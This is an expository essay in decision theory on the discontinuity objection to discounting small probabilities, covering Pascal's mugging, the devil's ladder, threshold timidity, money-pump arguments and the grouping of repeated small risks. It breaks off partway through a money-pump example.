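# The discontinuity objection to discounting small probabilities

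## Why some philosophers would ignore very small chances

The discontinuity objection is an argument in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. It concerns probability discounting, the view that an agent may, or must, treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. According to the objection, any such threshold makes the value of a gamble change abruptly, or makes the ranking of gambles absurd, when a probability crosses it. Philosophers came to discounting because the standard theory of choice has strange consequences when a very small chance comes with a very large prize.

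The standard theory compares prospects, which are options described by their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes. A prospect's expected value is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $5. An agent who cares only about money and follows expected value would take the ticket over $4 in hand, and would take $6 in hand over the ticket. Outcomes can also be years of happy life or numbers of people saved, and decision theorists often use "utility" for the number that measures an outcome's worth to the agent.

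### Large prizes at long odds

The oldest problem case is the St Petersburg game. Someone flips a fair coin until it first lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, and in general $2ⁿ if it takes n. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on without end), so the expected value is infinite. An agent who maximizes expected value would therefore pay any finite fee to play. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that the player has a ¾ chance of winning no more than $4.

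Gabriel Cramer in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 responded to the St. Petersburg game by arguing that an extra coin matters less to someone who already has many. This resolves the original game, which has money prizes. It does not help if the prizes grow fast enough to make up for this effect, or if they are something that matters just as much however much of it one has, such as, perhaps, days of life.

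The problem also arises without infinite sums. Nick Bostrom published an example called Pascal's mugging in 2009, after informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, and *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) retells it. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal is nearly sure that the man is lying. Suppose he puts the chance that the man will keep his promise at one in ten quadrillion. The offer is then worth a hundred happy days in expectation, which is a lot for ten livres. If Pascal is more sceptical, the mugger can promise more days. Pascal then ends up paying unless his doubts grow as fast as the promises, as some philosophers argue they should.

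Both cases involve recklessness, also called fanaticism. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) define it as the claim that for any finite payoff x, however good, and any positive probability p, however tiny, there is some finite payoff y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for sure. Anyone who ranks prospects by expected value and puts no upper limit on value must accept this, because the chance of y has the higher expected value whenever y is worth more than 1/p times as much as x. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, takes such choices, in which the agent almost certainly gets nothing, to be an apparent counterexample to expected value theory.

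### What recklessness costs

A defender of recklessness can say that our intuitions are simply bad at very large numbers. Beckstead and Thomas grant that this has some force, and so they look for trouble that does not depend on how the cases feel. They find it in two principles of dominance:

- *Outcome-outcome dominance*: if the outcome of A would be at least as good as the outcome of B no matter what happens, then A is at least as good as B.
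- *Prospect-outcome dominance*: if prospect A is strictly better than each possible outcome of prospect B, then A is strictly better than B.

A reckless agent cannot satisfy both outcome-outcome dominance and prospect-outcome dominance. For any payoff x₀, recklessness implies that there is a payoff x₁ such that a ½ chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure, a payoff x₂ such that a ¼ chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, and so on. We can then construct a gamble A that offers a ½ chance of x₁, a ¼ chance of x₂, and in general a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ. By outcome-outcome dominance, A is at least as good as a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ alone, which is better than xₙ₋₁ for sure. Since this holds for every n, A is better than each of its possible outcomes. By prospect-outcome dominance, A would then be better than itself, which is impossible.

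The oddity is clearer with two independent copies of the gamble. Whatever the second copy paid, the agent would swap the winnings for a ticket to the first, even though the first copy is no better than the second. The derivation doesn't use expected value. It needs only recklessness, the dominance principles and transitivity (if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C), so the problem extends well beyond expected value theory.

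The other problem is what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession, which means preferring any non-zero chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff for sure. Recklessness leads to this because a reckless agent already prefers a tiny chance of some huge finite payoff to the sure thing, and the same chance of an infinite payoff is at least as good. But a merely reckless agent requires a larger prize as the odds get worse, while an agent obsessed with infinity would settle for a finite payoff only if the infinite one were proven impossible.

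This supports discounting only indirectly. Beckstead and Thomas do not endorse discounting, and they argue that timidity, their name for the alternative to recklessness, also has serious problems. One could also avoid recklessness by putting an upper limit on value, as the usual axioms of expected utility theory require. But such a limit is hard to reconcile with some common moral views. On the most natural reading of utilitarianism, helping n people by a given amount is n times as good as helping one, however large n is. Discounting appeals to people who want to keep this view and still refuse the mugger.

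### The case for discounting

Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, proposed ignoring very small chances before either of the answers based on the usefulness of money appeared. His original game of 1713 used a die, with prizes that doubled until a six came up. In a February 1714 letter to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort (*Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, translated 2013), he observed that a player who paid the infinite sum given by the calculation would certainly lose by it. He concluded that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expectation.

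Bernoulli did not think Cramer had found the real reason for declining the game. He replied in July 1728 that people refuse to stake 20 coins on it because they are almost certain to lose them, and that what they could do with a hundred million coins is irrelevant. In the same letter he admitted that he could not say where a probability becomes small enough to ignore. He saw no more reason to count a chance of 1/100 as nothing than a chance of 1/99, which is already the worry behind the discontinuity objection. His own cutoff changed between 1728, when he treated the 1/32 chance of 16 coins as zero and valued the coin game at 2 coins, and 1732, when he counted that chance and got 2½.

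In the strongest modern version of the view, we are required to discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever utilities go with them. Monton (2019) argues for this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* on the grounds that people who follow the standard theory will, with high probability, needlessly end up poor and on death's door in the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging. Monton concludes that we should not maximize expected utility.

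Kosonen gives a case in which the long-run argument for maximising expected value recommends against maximising it. The argument is that over enough repetitions, the average result almost certainly lands close to the expected value. In Kosonen's case, Satan offers humanity a wager in which losing means fifty years of agony, and he repeats the offer every fifty years. If humanity accepts all 20 million offers, the chance of ever winning is one in a googolplex, a number with more digits than the visible universe has atoms. If the prize is large enough, accepting has the higher expected value each time. But if the long run matters because one should adopt whatever policy is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best, then one should refuse. This does not establish that small probabilities should be discounted, but it removes one of the main reasons for thinking that Monton's agents are making a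 mistake.

Nicholas J. J. Smith argued in 2014 that for any lottery in any decision problem, there is some positive probability ε such that the agent *need not* consider outcomes less likely than ε in order to decide rationally. The size of ε may differ from one decision to another. His argument, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rests on the limits of precision rather than on the bad results of considering very small chances. Decision theory already contains a norm to ignore outcomes of probability zero, and he reasons that this norm must come with a tolerance, because no one can reasonably demand infinite precision in meeting an exact value. A carpenter who has to cut a plank two metres long, for example, has done the job if the plank is very slightly longer. Since probabilities cannot be negative, the tolerance runs from zero up to ε.

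Nicholas Smith's account of why neglecting a tiny chance is no error seems persuasive to me for decisions in which people have only rough probabilities. It is weaker where the odds are exact and easy to compute, as in the St Petersburg game. It also permits people to neglect tiny chances without requiring them to, so an agent could accept everything Smith says, still count the tiny chances, and pay a fortune to play. Calling that agent irrational requires Monton's stronger conclusion, which Monton supports with a different argument, based on the bad results of the standard theory.

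### How small is very small?

Those who have named a threshold have mostly based it on risks that people ignore in everyday life. In 1777, the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000. According to the mortality tables of his day, the odds against a 56-year-old man dying within the next 24 hours were 10,189 to 1, and a man of that age who believes he is healthy gives that risk no thought. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Kosonen reports that this was the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which Condorcet thought would worry nobody. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he is willing to ignore the chance of a fair coin landing tails at least fifty times in a row.

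The proposed thresholds differ widely, with Monton's some fourteen billion times smaller than Condorcet's. The older proposals also rely on the fact that people ignore certain risks, which does not show that they are right to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Buffon. One might add that a healthy man may be calm about dying tomorrow more because he can do little about it than because the chance is small. Monton holds that the threshold is up to each person, within reason. Kosonen finds this acceptable for an individual's own preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which prospect is in fact better.

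### Stating the rule

Monton conceded that the view was unfinished, writing, "I don't have a perfectly rational, reasonable decision theory to hand you". The difficulty is that "ignore improbable outcomes" does not specify what counts as one outcome. A shuffled deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. One of them is certain to occur, even though the probability of each is far below anyone's threshold.

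In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) gives a version with money at stake. A device picks a whole number at random from −1 to some large N, and the player receives that many dollars. If N is 99,998, there are 100,000 equally likely results, so each has a probability of 1 in 100,000, well under Buffon's threshold. The average payment is almost $50,000 and the player can lose at most one dollar, but an agent who ignores every outcome below the threshold has no outcomes left to evaluate.

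One repair is to count two outcomes as the same whenever the agent is indifferent between them. This works for the deck of cards if the agent cares only whether the top card is red. It fails for Pruss's game because every result pays a different sum. The agent could lower the threshold until some outcome is no longer ignored, but Kosonen notes that this does not help when every outcome has probability zero, as with an ideally sharp dart that must hit some exact point on a board.

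The remaining options are to accept the problem or to change what the threshold applies to. A raffle can be used to compare three versions of the rule. It has 1,000 tickets, and the agent holds one chosen at random. Of these, 980 are blank, 8 pay $100, 8 pay $200 and 4 pay $1,000,000. The threshold here is 1 in 100, the chance of holding one of ten particular tickets. This is far too high for real use, but it makes the example easy to follow.

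*Naive discounting* drops each outcome whose own probability is below the threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, and calculates the expected value. Each of the three prizes has fewer than ten tickets, so this method drops all three and leaves only the blanks.

*Stochastic discounting* counts each additional gain only if the probability of getting at least that total reaches the threshold. Twenty tickets pay at least $100, so the first $100 counts, with probability 0.02. Twelve pay at least $200, so the next $100 counts, with probability 0.012. Only four pay more than $200, too few to reach the threshold, so the rest of the million doesn't count. The result is the same as if the four best tickets each paid $200.

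Under *tail discounting*, the agent orders the outcomes from worst to best and, except to break ties, ignores an amount of probability equal to the threshold at each end. Here the agent ignores ten blanks at the bottom, and the four million-dollar tickets and six of the $200 tickets at the top. The agent then averages over the remaining 980 tickets.

| Rule | What counts | Worth of a ticket |
|---|---|---|
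| Expected value | All 1,000 tickets | $4,002.40 |
| Naive discounting | The 980 blanks | $0 |
| Stochastic discounting | The first $100 and the next $100 | $3.20 |
| Tail discounting | The middle 980 tickets | About $1.22 |

Naive discounting also violates dominance. An agent who follows it is indifferent between the raffle ticket and a worthless scrap of paper, even though the ticket can never pay less than the scrap and might pay a million.

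The other two rules avoid that fault. They also handle finely divided outcomes better, because they use the probability of doing at least as well, or at least as badly, as a given outcome. In Pruss's game, with Buffon's threshold, tail discounting removes the ten lowest and ten highest results and leaves the average unchanged at $49,998.50.

Stochastic discounting needs a zero point from which to count gains and losses, and the choice of zero can reverse a decision. Kosonen considers an agent with $2,000 and a discounting threshold of 0.02, who can take either a sure $1 or a gamble with a 0.01 chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise a gain of $10. Measured as changes from the present, the loss is too improbable to count, so the gamble is worth $9.90 and the sure option $1. Measured as final wealth, the agent is certain to have at least $1,000, so nothing is discounted, and the sure option is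 better because it is worth $2,001 and the gamble about $2,000. Kosonen thinks the first way of measuring fits the motive for discounting better, because under the second a tiny chance of a huge loss can still determine the choice.

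## The jump in value at the threshold, and the replies to it

The simplest form of the discontinuity objection builds on Nicolaus Bernoulli's worry about 1/100 and 1/99. Once an agent has a threshold, a difference that small can greatly change a gamble's value. Suppose a gamble pays v with probability p and nothing otherwise. Under naive discounting, it is worth pv when p is at or above the threshold t and nothing when p is below t, so its value drops by tv as p falls below t.

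With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, a gamble that could save 1,000,000 lives is worth 100 lives if the chance of success is exactly 1 in 10,000, and nothing if it is 1 in 10,001. For someone who maximises expected value, the same change in probability lowers the gamble's value by only about a hundredth of a life. The drop at the threshold grows without limit as the prize grows, and is 100,000 lives for a prize of a billion. With a lower threshold, a larger prize produces the same drop. At Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, a prize of 2 × 10¹⁷ lives again gives a drop of 100. Stochastic discounting gives the same figures, since it is equivalent to naive discounting for gambles with a single prize.

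A sudden jump in value can be reasonable when a small change affects what happens. One more dollar can matter enormously to someone who is a dollar short of the fare home, because it determines whether they can make the trip. Crossing the probability threshold, however, leaves the possible outcomes the same and hardly changes their probabilities.

### The devil's ladder

Beckstead and Thomas build a more general argument from a story. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

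Someone who approves of every swap in the series is reckless, while someone who refuses a swap however much the devil raises the payoff is timid, because they hold that a slight fall in the probability of some payoff outweighs any finite increase in its size. The remaining option is to deny transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the one before, even though the last is not better than the first.

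Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of prospects must take at least one of these options. If a theory is not timid, we can start from any sure payoff and repeatedly lower the probability slightly, each time raising the payoff enough to make the prospect better. These steps cannot shrink toward some probability without ever passing it, because any standard of slightness covers a small interval around each probability, so one step reaches that probability and the next goes below it. A finite number of steps therefore leads from certainty to any chance, however tiny, and by transitivity the tiny chance of the final payoff is better than the original sure payoff. The proof does not use expected value or the particular numbers in the story.

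A discounter is timid, and we can calculate the deal at which the timidity begins. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the last acceptable ticket comes from deal 9,205 and works with probability 1.0007 in 10,000. The ticket from deal 9,206 works with probability 0.9997 in 10,000. Under naive discounting, the first ticket is worth about 10⁹²⁰¹ years and the second is worth nothing, which is less than the single year the owner started with. With a threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, the same drop in value occurs after deal 35,214.

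Refusing a swap may not seem terrible when only one's own lifespan is at stake, so Francis, in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, changes the payoff to lives saved. Each further ticket then multiplies the expected number of people saved by almost ten, and refusing it on other people's behalf is much harder to defend.

### Threshold timidity

A person who thinks there is an upper limit to how good extra years can be is also timid, and will refuse one of the devil's tickets because the payoff of the ticket in hand is already close to that limit. The discounter's refusal doesn't depend on how good the payoff already is. Beckstead and Thomas call this stronger form of timidity "threshold timidity". It means that no payoff with a probability below the threshold is ever better than any positive payoff with a probability above it. For example, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability one trillionth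 of a percent below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability two trillionths of a percent higher.

They find the corresponding condition for bad outcomes even less tenable. Under that condition, the discounter would rather expose 10⁸⁰ people to terrible suffering with a probability just under the threshold than expose one person to it with a probability just over the threshold.

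A discounter might reply that a loss of probability at the threshold is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas's argument against timid theories in general makes this reply hard to maintain. They imagine a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives if someone draws the golden ticket in a raffle. A new design would save 10,000 instead, but 1% of the time it would fail and save only 999. The new design looks plainly better. Each further redesign multiplies the main payoff by ten and saves one fewer life on failure, until failure saves nobody. Anyone who accepts all of these changes has accepted that a large enough payoff makes up for a 1% fall in its probability.

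Now suppose the chance of drawing the golden ticket is 1.005 in 10,000 and the agent uses Buffon's threshold. The chance of saving 10,000 lives under the new design is then just under 1 in 10,000, so the agent ignores it. Under naive discounting, the new design is worthless. Under stochastic and tail discounting, only the first 999 lives count, against 1,000 for the old design. All three rules therefore favour the old design, even though the new one would save ten times as many people in 99 of every 100 winning draws and only one fewer in the other.

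### Smoothing the threshold

An obvious fix is to let the weight of a probability rise gradually from zero instead of jumping to its full value at the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas's refined version of tail discounting already does this. Below the threshold t, a chance has infinitesimal weight (smaller than any positive real number), which is used only to break ties. Between t and 1 − t, the weight of a probability p rises linearly and is approximately (p − t)/(1 − 2t). The table shows what a chance of saving a million lives is worth when t is 1 in 10,000.

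| Probability | Expected value | Naive discounting | Refined tail discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 in 10,000 | 99 lives | 0 | 0, except to break ties |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 lives | 100 lives | 0, except to break ties |
| 1.01 in 10,000 | 101 lives | 101 lives | About 1 life |
| 2 in 10,000 | 200 lives | 200 lives | About 100 lives |

The last column has no jump, so the simple version of the objection fails against refined tail discounting. But threshold timidity remains, because one life multiplied by a very small positive weight is still worth more than 10⁸⁰ lives multiplied by an infinitesimal weight. On the devil's ladder, an agent who uses refined tail discounting also stops at deal 9,205. Beckstead and Thomas remark that their arguments would not change if the curve had no corner at the threshold, either.

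Avoiding threshold timidity as well requires giving every positive probability a positive real weight. Suppose the weight is p², which shrinks very fast as p falls. In the version of Pascal's mugging described earlier, the mugger then has to promise 10³⁴ happy days instead of 10¹⁸ to make the offer worth a hundred happy days, but he can promise that just as easily. Whatever the weight w, a chance at a prize more than 1/w times as good as the sure thing will beat it, so the agent is reckless if value has no upper limit. An upper limit would prevent this, but discounting appealed in the first place to people who do not accept one.

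An agent who follows a rule that multiplies the value of a prize by a weight for its probability seems to be either threshold-timid or reckless. The agent is threshold-timid if some positive probabilities have no weight except to break ties, since there is then a threshold, and reckless if all positive probabilities have some weight.

### Continuity and its money pump

Discounting also conflicts with Continuity, one of the axioms that together entail expected utility theory. If prospect X is better than prospect Y, and Y is better than prospect Z, Continuity requires some mixture of X and Z to be better than Y and some other mixture to be worse. If X is better than Y, a small enough risk of getting Z instead of X should not reverse the ranking.

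Let X be a chance of exactly 1 in 10,000 of winning $1,000,000, let Y be one dollar for sure, and let Z be nothing. A naive discounter with Buffon's threshold values X at $100 and so prefers it to the dollar. But any mixture of X with Z, even one that yields X with probability 0.999999, puts the chance of the million below the threshold, so the discounter values the mixture at nothing and prefers the dollar.

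Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, argues that people who discount small probabilities can be exploited as a result. In the set-up from Kosonen's thesis, the agent starts with a mixture of X and Z, and an exploiter offers X for a fee. With the figures above, the mixture is worth nothing under naive discounting, so the agent would pay $50 for X. This raises the chance of winning the million by one in ten billion, which adds a hundredth of a cent to the expected winnings. With probability 0.999999 the agent would have had X anyway, in which case the exploiter has given nothing in return for the $50.

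One reply is to make t the highest probability that the agent ignores, instead of the lowest that counts. X must then offer a chance slightly above t, and a mixture close enough to X will also stay above t, so this failure of Continuity goes away. Kosonen shows that a related axiom fails instead. Every chance of the fortune above t is better than the dollar, but t itself is not, so there is no smallest chance at least as good as the dollar. The exploiter can still profit by starting from a chance just above t.

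Kosonen lists naive, stochastic and tail discounting among the rules that fail in these ways. This is correct for naive and stochastic discounting, and for a simple form of tail discounting that counts a payoff in full once its chance reaches the threshold. The refined form of tail discounting avoids these failures. It gives a chance of exactly t only infinitesimal weight, so X is not better than the dollar to begin with. Above t, the weight rises almost exactly as fast as the probability, so for any given prize the agent will pay hardly more for a small increase in probability than an expected value maximiser would. The exploiter can raise the fee by offering ever larger prizes, but that works on anyone who maximises expected value without an upper limit.

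A further argument of Kosonen's implies that even refined tail discounting violates Continuity, because of its tie-breaking rule. Suppose two gambles differ only in how much they pay in an event too improbable to count. The tie-breaking rule favors the one that pays more. But if we mix that gamble with even the slightest extra chance of getting nothing, its ordinary prizes become less likely, and that loss outweighs any tie-break. An exploiter can use this violation too, but collects the fee only if the very improbable event occurs.

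It is not clear how much these pumps prove. Kosonen adapts the main one from *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), where Gustafsson calls it "almost a money-pump argument" because the agent does not lose for sure. The agent gets a very small chance of a different outcome in return for the fee. Concluding that paying is irrational requires an extra principle, roughly that a rational agent who could walk away will not knowingly pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of ending up with anything different. Gustafsson finds that principle compelling but allows that it may be less plausible than the ordinary ban on sure losses. Kosonen considers this pump less worrying than another, based on the Independence axiom, in which the agent pays and gets nothing in return. Still, $50 for a hundredth of a cent is a poor trade, and the agent makes it only because of where the threshold is.

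### Personal, optional and vague thresholds

Monton lets each person choose a threshold, within reason. This is a good answer to the complaint that any particular number is arbitrary, since there need be no right number. But the value of a gamble still falls by tv at whatever threshold t a person picks. Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should discount small probabilities regardless of the utilities involved, so v can be as large as one likes.

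On Nicholas Smith's more flexible view, discounting is optional and the threshold can vary between decisions. Kosonen notes that in a problem with finitely many outcomes, the threshold could lie below every relevant probability. An agent on the devil's ladder could therefore avoid any jump by setting the threshold below the probability of the last deal, but would then take all 50,000 deals. An agent who sets the threshold higher and stops partway down is threshold-timid like any other discounter. Nicholas Smith need not say, however, that everyone ought to rank the prospects that way.

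The most promising reply is that the threshold is vague. Beckstead and Thomas trace the idea to Martin Peterson's work on de minimis risks, those too small to be worth regulating, and Barrett defends it more fully. Barrett accepts that a large enough gain makes up for a slight loss of probability, provided that neither probability is negligible. The devil's argument must then also assume that no single step takes us from a probability that matters to one that is negligible. Assumptions of this kind produce the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, but removing enough of them does. We know that something is wrong with sorites arguments, even though philosophers disagree about what it is.

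Several philosophers have denied that arguments like the devil's are sorites arguments. Derek Parfit objected that each step in a sorites supposedly makes no difference, whereas each step in these arguments is supposed to be an improvement. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, answers with an artificial example. Say that one pleasure outdoes another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has more total intensity. In a series of pleasures, each twice as long as the one before and very slightly less intense, every pleasure seems to outdo its predecessor, but the final one is barely noticeable and so cannot outdo the first. Here too each step is supposed to be an improvement, yet the whole puzzle comes from the vagueness of "ecstatic".

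Thomas also explains why we are tempted to accept each step. On one leading theory of vagueness, a claim is true if it holds on every acceptable way of making the vague words precise, and nearly true if it holds on almost all of them. Suppose any threshold between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million is an acceptable way of making "negligible" precise. The cut-off could then come after any of about 4,600 of the devil's deals. For each of those deals, the claim that the next is better fails only for the narrow range of thresholds between the two deals' probabilities, so it is nearly true, and we easily mistake it for true. But a long chain of nearly true claims can lead to a false conclusion.

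This seems a good answer to the devil's ladder as an argument for recklessness. It is less satisfactory as an account of what a discounter should do, because wherever we draw the line there is still a drop of tv, or at least threshold timidity. Thomas replies to the corresponding worry about "ecstatic" that hidden cut-offs are a problem for the theory of vagueness just described, which its supporters have to explain away in any case. But it usually matters little whether a borderline pleasure counts as ecstatic, whereas 10⁸⁰ lives may depend on whether a borderline chance counts as negligible, and the agent has to choose. The agent could average over the acceptable thresholds, but that amounts to smoothing. If there is a lowest acceptable threshold, chances below it get no weight and threshold timidity returns there, and if there isn't, every chance gets some weight and recklessness returns.

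### Long shots above the threshold and risks below it

A threshold may also fail to exclude the gambles that made people want one. Beckstead and Thomas suppose a threshold of 0.00001. A discounter who sets no upper limit on value will still give up any sure good, however great, for a 0.000011 chance of some larger finite good, which is hardly less objectionable than doing so for a 0.00001 chance. Likewise, on the devil's ladder, a discounter who uses Buffon's threshold has by deal 9,205 exchanged a certain year of life for a 99.99% chance of dying that night. One who uses Monton's keeps trading until the ticket works about once in 2 quadrillion times.

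Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any probability threshold excludes all and only the objectionable long shots. They allow that a vague threshold might come closer, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable. But vagueness is of limited help, because one long shot can be objectionable while another with the same probability is not, and no threshold, sharp or vague, can separate the two. For example, a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal crash is a good reason to fasten a seat belt, but the same chance of a vast fortune is a poor reason to give up one's last year of life.

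Hayden Wilkinson, quoted by Barrett, charges that people who reject recklessness become "absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in probability". Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, finds the opposite fault below the threshold. In Barrington's example, a clinician with an absolute duty not to kill patients ignores risks under 1 in 500,000. An ordinary dose of a vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of a defect that kills the patient. Out of curiosity, the clinician has mixed a chemical into one dose, turning it pink and making it a hundred times more dangerous. Both risks are below the threshold, so the clinician has no preference between the two doses.

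Discounters can respond by adding a rule for breaking ties. One suggestion is to prefer any option that is at least as good in every possible state and better in some. Barrington describes a choice between two brain implants that this rule does not settle. Each implant cures depression in patients with suitable genes, and the two kinds of patient are equally common. Both have the same small chance of paralysing the patient, but when that happens only the second still cures the depression. The second is the better choice, but it is not at least as good in every state, because some patients respond only to the first. Tail discounting can handle both cases by breaking ties according to the expected value of the outcomes it otherwise ignores. However, a tie-breaker matters only when the options are otherwise exactly equal. If the pink dose were a cent cheaper, a tail discounter who cared at all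 about the cent would choose it.

The other response is to move the threshold to 1 in 50 million, so that the pink dose's risk counts and the ordinary dose's does not. The clinician then prefers the ordinary dose to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the pink dose. Barrington next adds a blue dose with a risk of 1 in a billion. To favour the blue dose over the ordinary one, the discounter has to move the threshold again, between their two risks. The ordinary dose's risk now counts, which rules it out for someone with an absolute duty not to kill. The clinician therefore prefers no vaccine to the ordinary dose, reversing the preference they had before the blue dose was added.

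## Repeated small risks and thresholds that shift with context

A discounter can also make bad choices when every individual risk is below the threshold. Suppose someone offers an agent a dollar to take a 1 in 20,000 risk of death. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the agent ignores the risk and takes the dollar. If the same offer comes again, the agent has the same reason to accept it. An agent who accepts 20,000 times has about a 63% chance of dying, and can gain at most $20,000.

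Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem of this kind in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016). Kosonen classes it as a problem about choices over time, and Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, sums up the result as accepting "arbitrarily high risk for arbitrarily little reward". This problem and the jump in value at the threshold both arise from giving small chances less than their full weight, but they are separate. In Isaacs's problem, the agent treats every offer alike, and the risks add up while the agent counts each one as nothing.

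Smoothing the threshold therefore doesn't help. Refined tail discounting gives a 1 in 20,000 chance of death only infinitesimal weight, so the agent still takes the dollar. An agent who has no threshold but weights each outcome by the square of its probability would also take it. If death counts as a loss of $10 million, that agent puts the cost of one round at two and a half cents, while an expected value maximiser puts it at $500 and declines the first offer.

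### Judging similar choices together

Monton and Nicholas Smith, in his 2016 reply to Isaacs, both answer that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. Someone who considers all 20,000 rounds as one plan will refuse it, because the chance of death is 63%, far above any proposed threshold.

Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), observes that people setting out on a short, familiar drive don't seriously consider whether they might cause a fatal accident. Yet most of them fasten their seatbelts. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay that defends discounting, explains this habit by the overall risk from driving. A driver who judges each mile of a 500-mile journey separately may reach a different verdict from one who judges the whole trip. If each mile carries a 1 in 100 million chance of death, a driver who uses Buffon's threshold and considers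 only the next mile never has a reason to wear a seatbelt. Over 450,000 miles, however, the chance of death is about 45 in 10,000.

This is a sensible account of seatbelts, but the jump now occurs at a certain number of repetitions instead of a certain size of risk. In the dollar game, two rounds carry a chance of death just under 1 in 10,000, and a third round raises it above the threshold. The table shows the value of a plan to play a fixed number of rounds, with death again counted as a loss of $10 million.

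| Rounds | Expected value | Stochastic discounting | Refined tail discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$499 | +$1 | +$1 |
| 2 | −$998 | +$2 | +$2 |
| 3 | −$1,497 | −$1,497 | −$497 |
| 4 | −$1,996 | −$1,996 | −$996 |

Under stochastic discounting, the third round costs the agent $1,499, although it adds no more risk than either of the first two. Refined tail discounting again avoids the jump. It puts the cost of the third round at $499, as expected value does, but it still lets the agent play the first two rounds as if they were safe.

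A plan to stop after two rounds is also hard to keep. An agent who has survived both rounds faces no further danger from them, and two more rounds again carry a risk just under the threshold. An agent who considers only future risks can therefore play all 20,000 rounds, two at a time. An agent who knows which offer will be the last can avoid this by predicting their own later choices, and will then turn down every offer except the final two. An agent who doesn't know this, just as drivers rarely know which trip will be their last, has to count risks they have already survived, which have no bearing on what happens next.

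It is also unclear which choices are similar enough to group. Suppose a year of driving and a year of cycling each carry a 0.6 in 10,000 chance of death. If the agent judges these risks separately, neither counts, and the agent needs neither a seatbelt nor a helmet. But together they come to about 1.2 in 10,000, which is enough for both to count. Barrington claims that discounting always has this defect, because what the agent does depends on how someone divides and describes the possibilities.

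One could put every risk of death over a lifetime into a single group. Their combined probability is well above the threshold, so each risk would count, however small, and the discounter would be back to using expected value for risks of death. A narrower group needs a reason for its boundary, and the phrase "relevantly similar" does not provide one. In *Against the de minimis principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that a threshold for ignorable risks will either lead people to ignore things they should not, even someone's certain death, or be unusable by ordinary people with limited information. Grouping seems to face the second problem, since few people could list all the similar risks they will ever take.

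Grouping one person's choices is not enough either. Kosonen describes someone who fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and the falling bullet has only a negligible chance of hitting any particular person, but it will probably hit somebody. If a discounter evaluates each person's prospects separately, the shot is better for everyone. To condemn it, the discounter has to add up the risks across people.

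A discounter might instead refuse to group risks at all. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) considers the opposite habit, in which people turn down a dollar whenever it comes with a tiny risk of great loss, and so forgo a fortune in the long run. It suggests that a choice can be reasonable in a single case even if always choosing that way would be a bad policy. This could excuse taking the dollar once, but it doesn't help someone who, like a driver, knows that the offer will keep coming.

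### The Independence money pump

Even a perfect rule for grouping would leave a problem that comes from the Independence axiom. Independence requires that if prospect X is better than prospect Y, then a gamble with a chance of X and otherwise a third prospect Z is better than a gamble with the same chance of Y and otherwise Z.

Discounters violate Independence because mixing can push the chance of one prospect's prize below the threshold while the other's stays above it. An agent with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 prefers a half chance of $10 million to a dollar for sure. Now suppose the agent gets the chosen prospect only if an event with a probability of 1.5 in 10,000 occurs, and otherwise gets nothing. The chance of the $10 million is then 0.75 in 10,000, which the agent ignores, but the chance of the dollar is 1.5 in 10,000, which the agent counts, so the agent now prefers the dollar.

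The same thing can happen with losses. Pruss (2023) finds it very odd "that a tiny probability of a terrible deal could be a good deal". Pruss adds that fading probabilities out does not remove the oddity as long as the agent completely neglects some positive probabilities.

Kosonen turns a violation of this sort into a money pump. Let the threshold be 0.02, which is again far too high for real use, and suppose the agent uses stochastic discounting. The agent holds a gamble that depends on an event E with a probability of 0.02. If E does not occur, the agent gets $1. If E occurs, a fair coin decides whether the agent gets $1 or loses $1,000,000. An exploiter then makes two offers:

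1. Before anyone knows whether E has occurred, the agent can pay half a cent to keep the gamble and receive no further offers.
2. If the agent declines and E occurs, the agent can cancel the coin toss free of charge and walk away with nothing.

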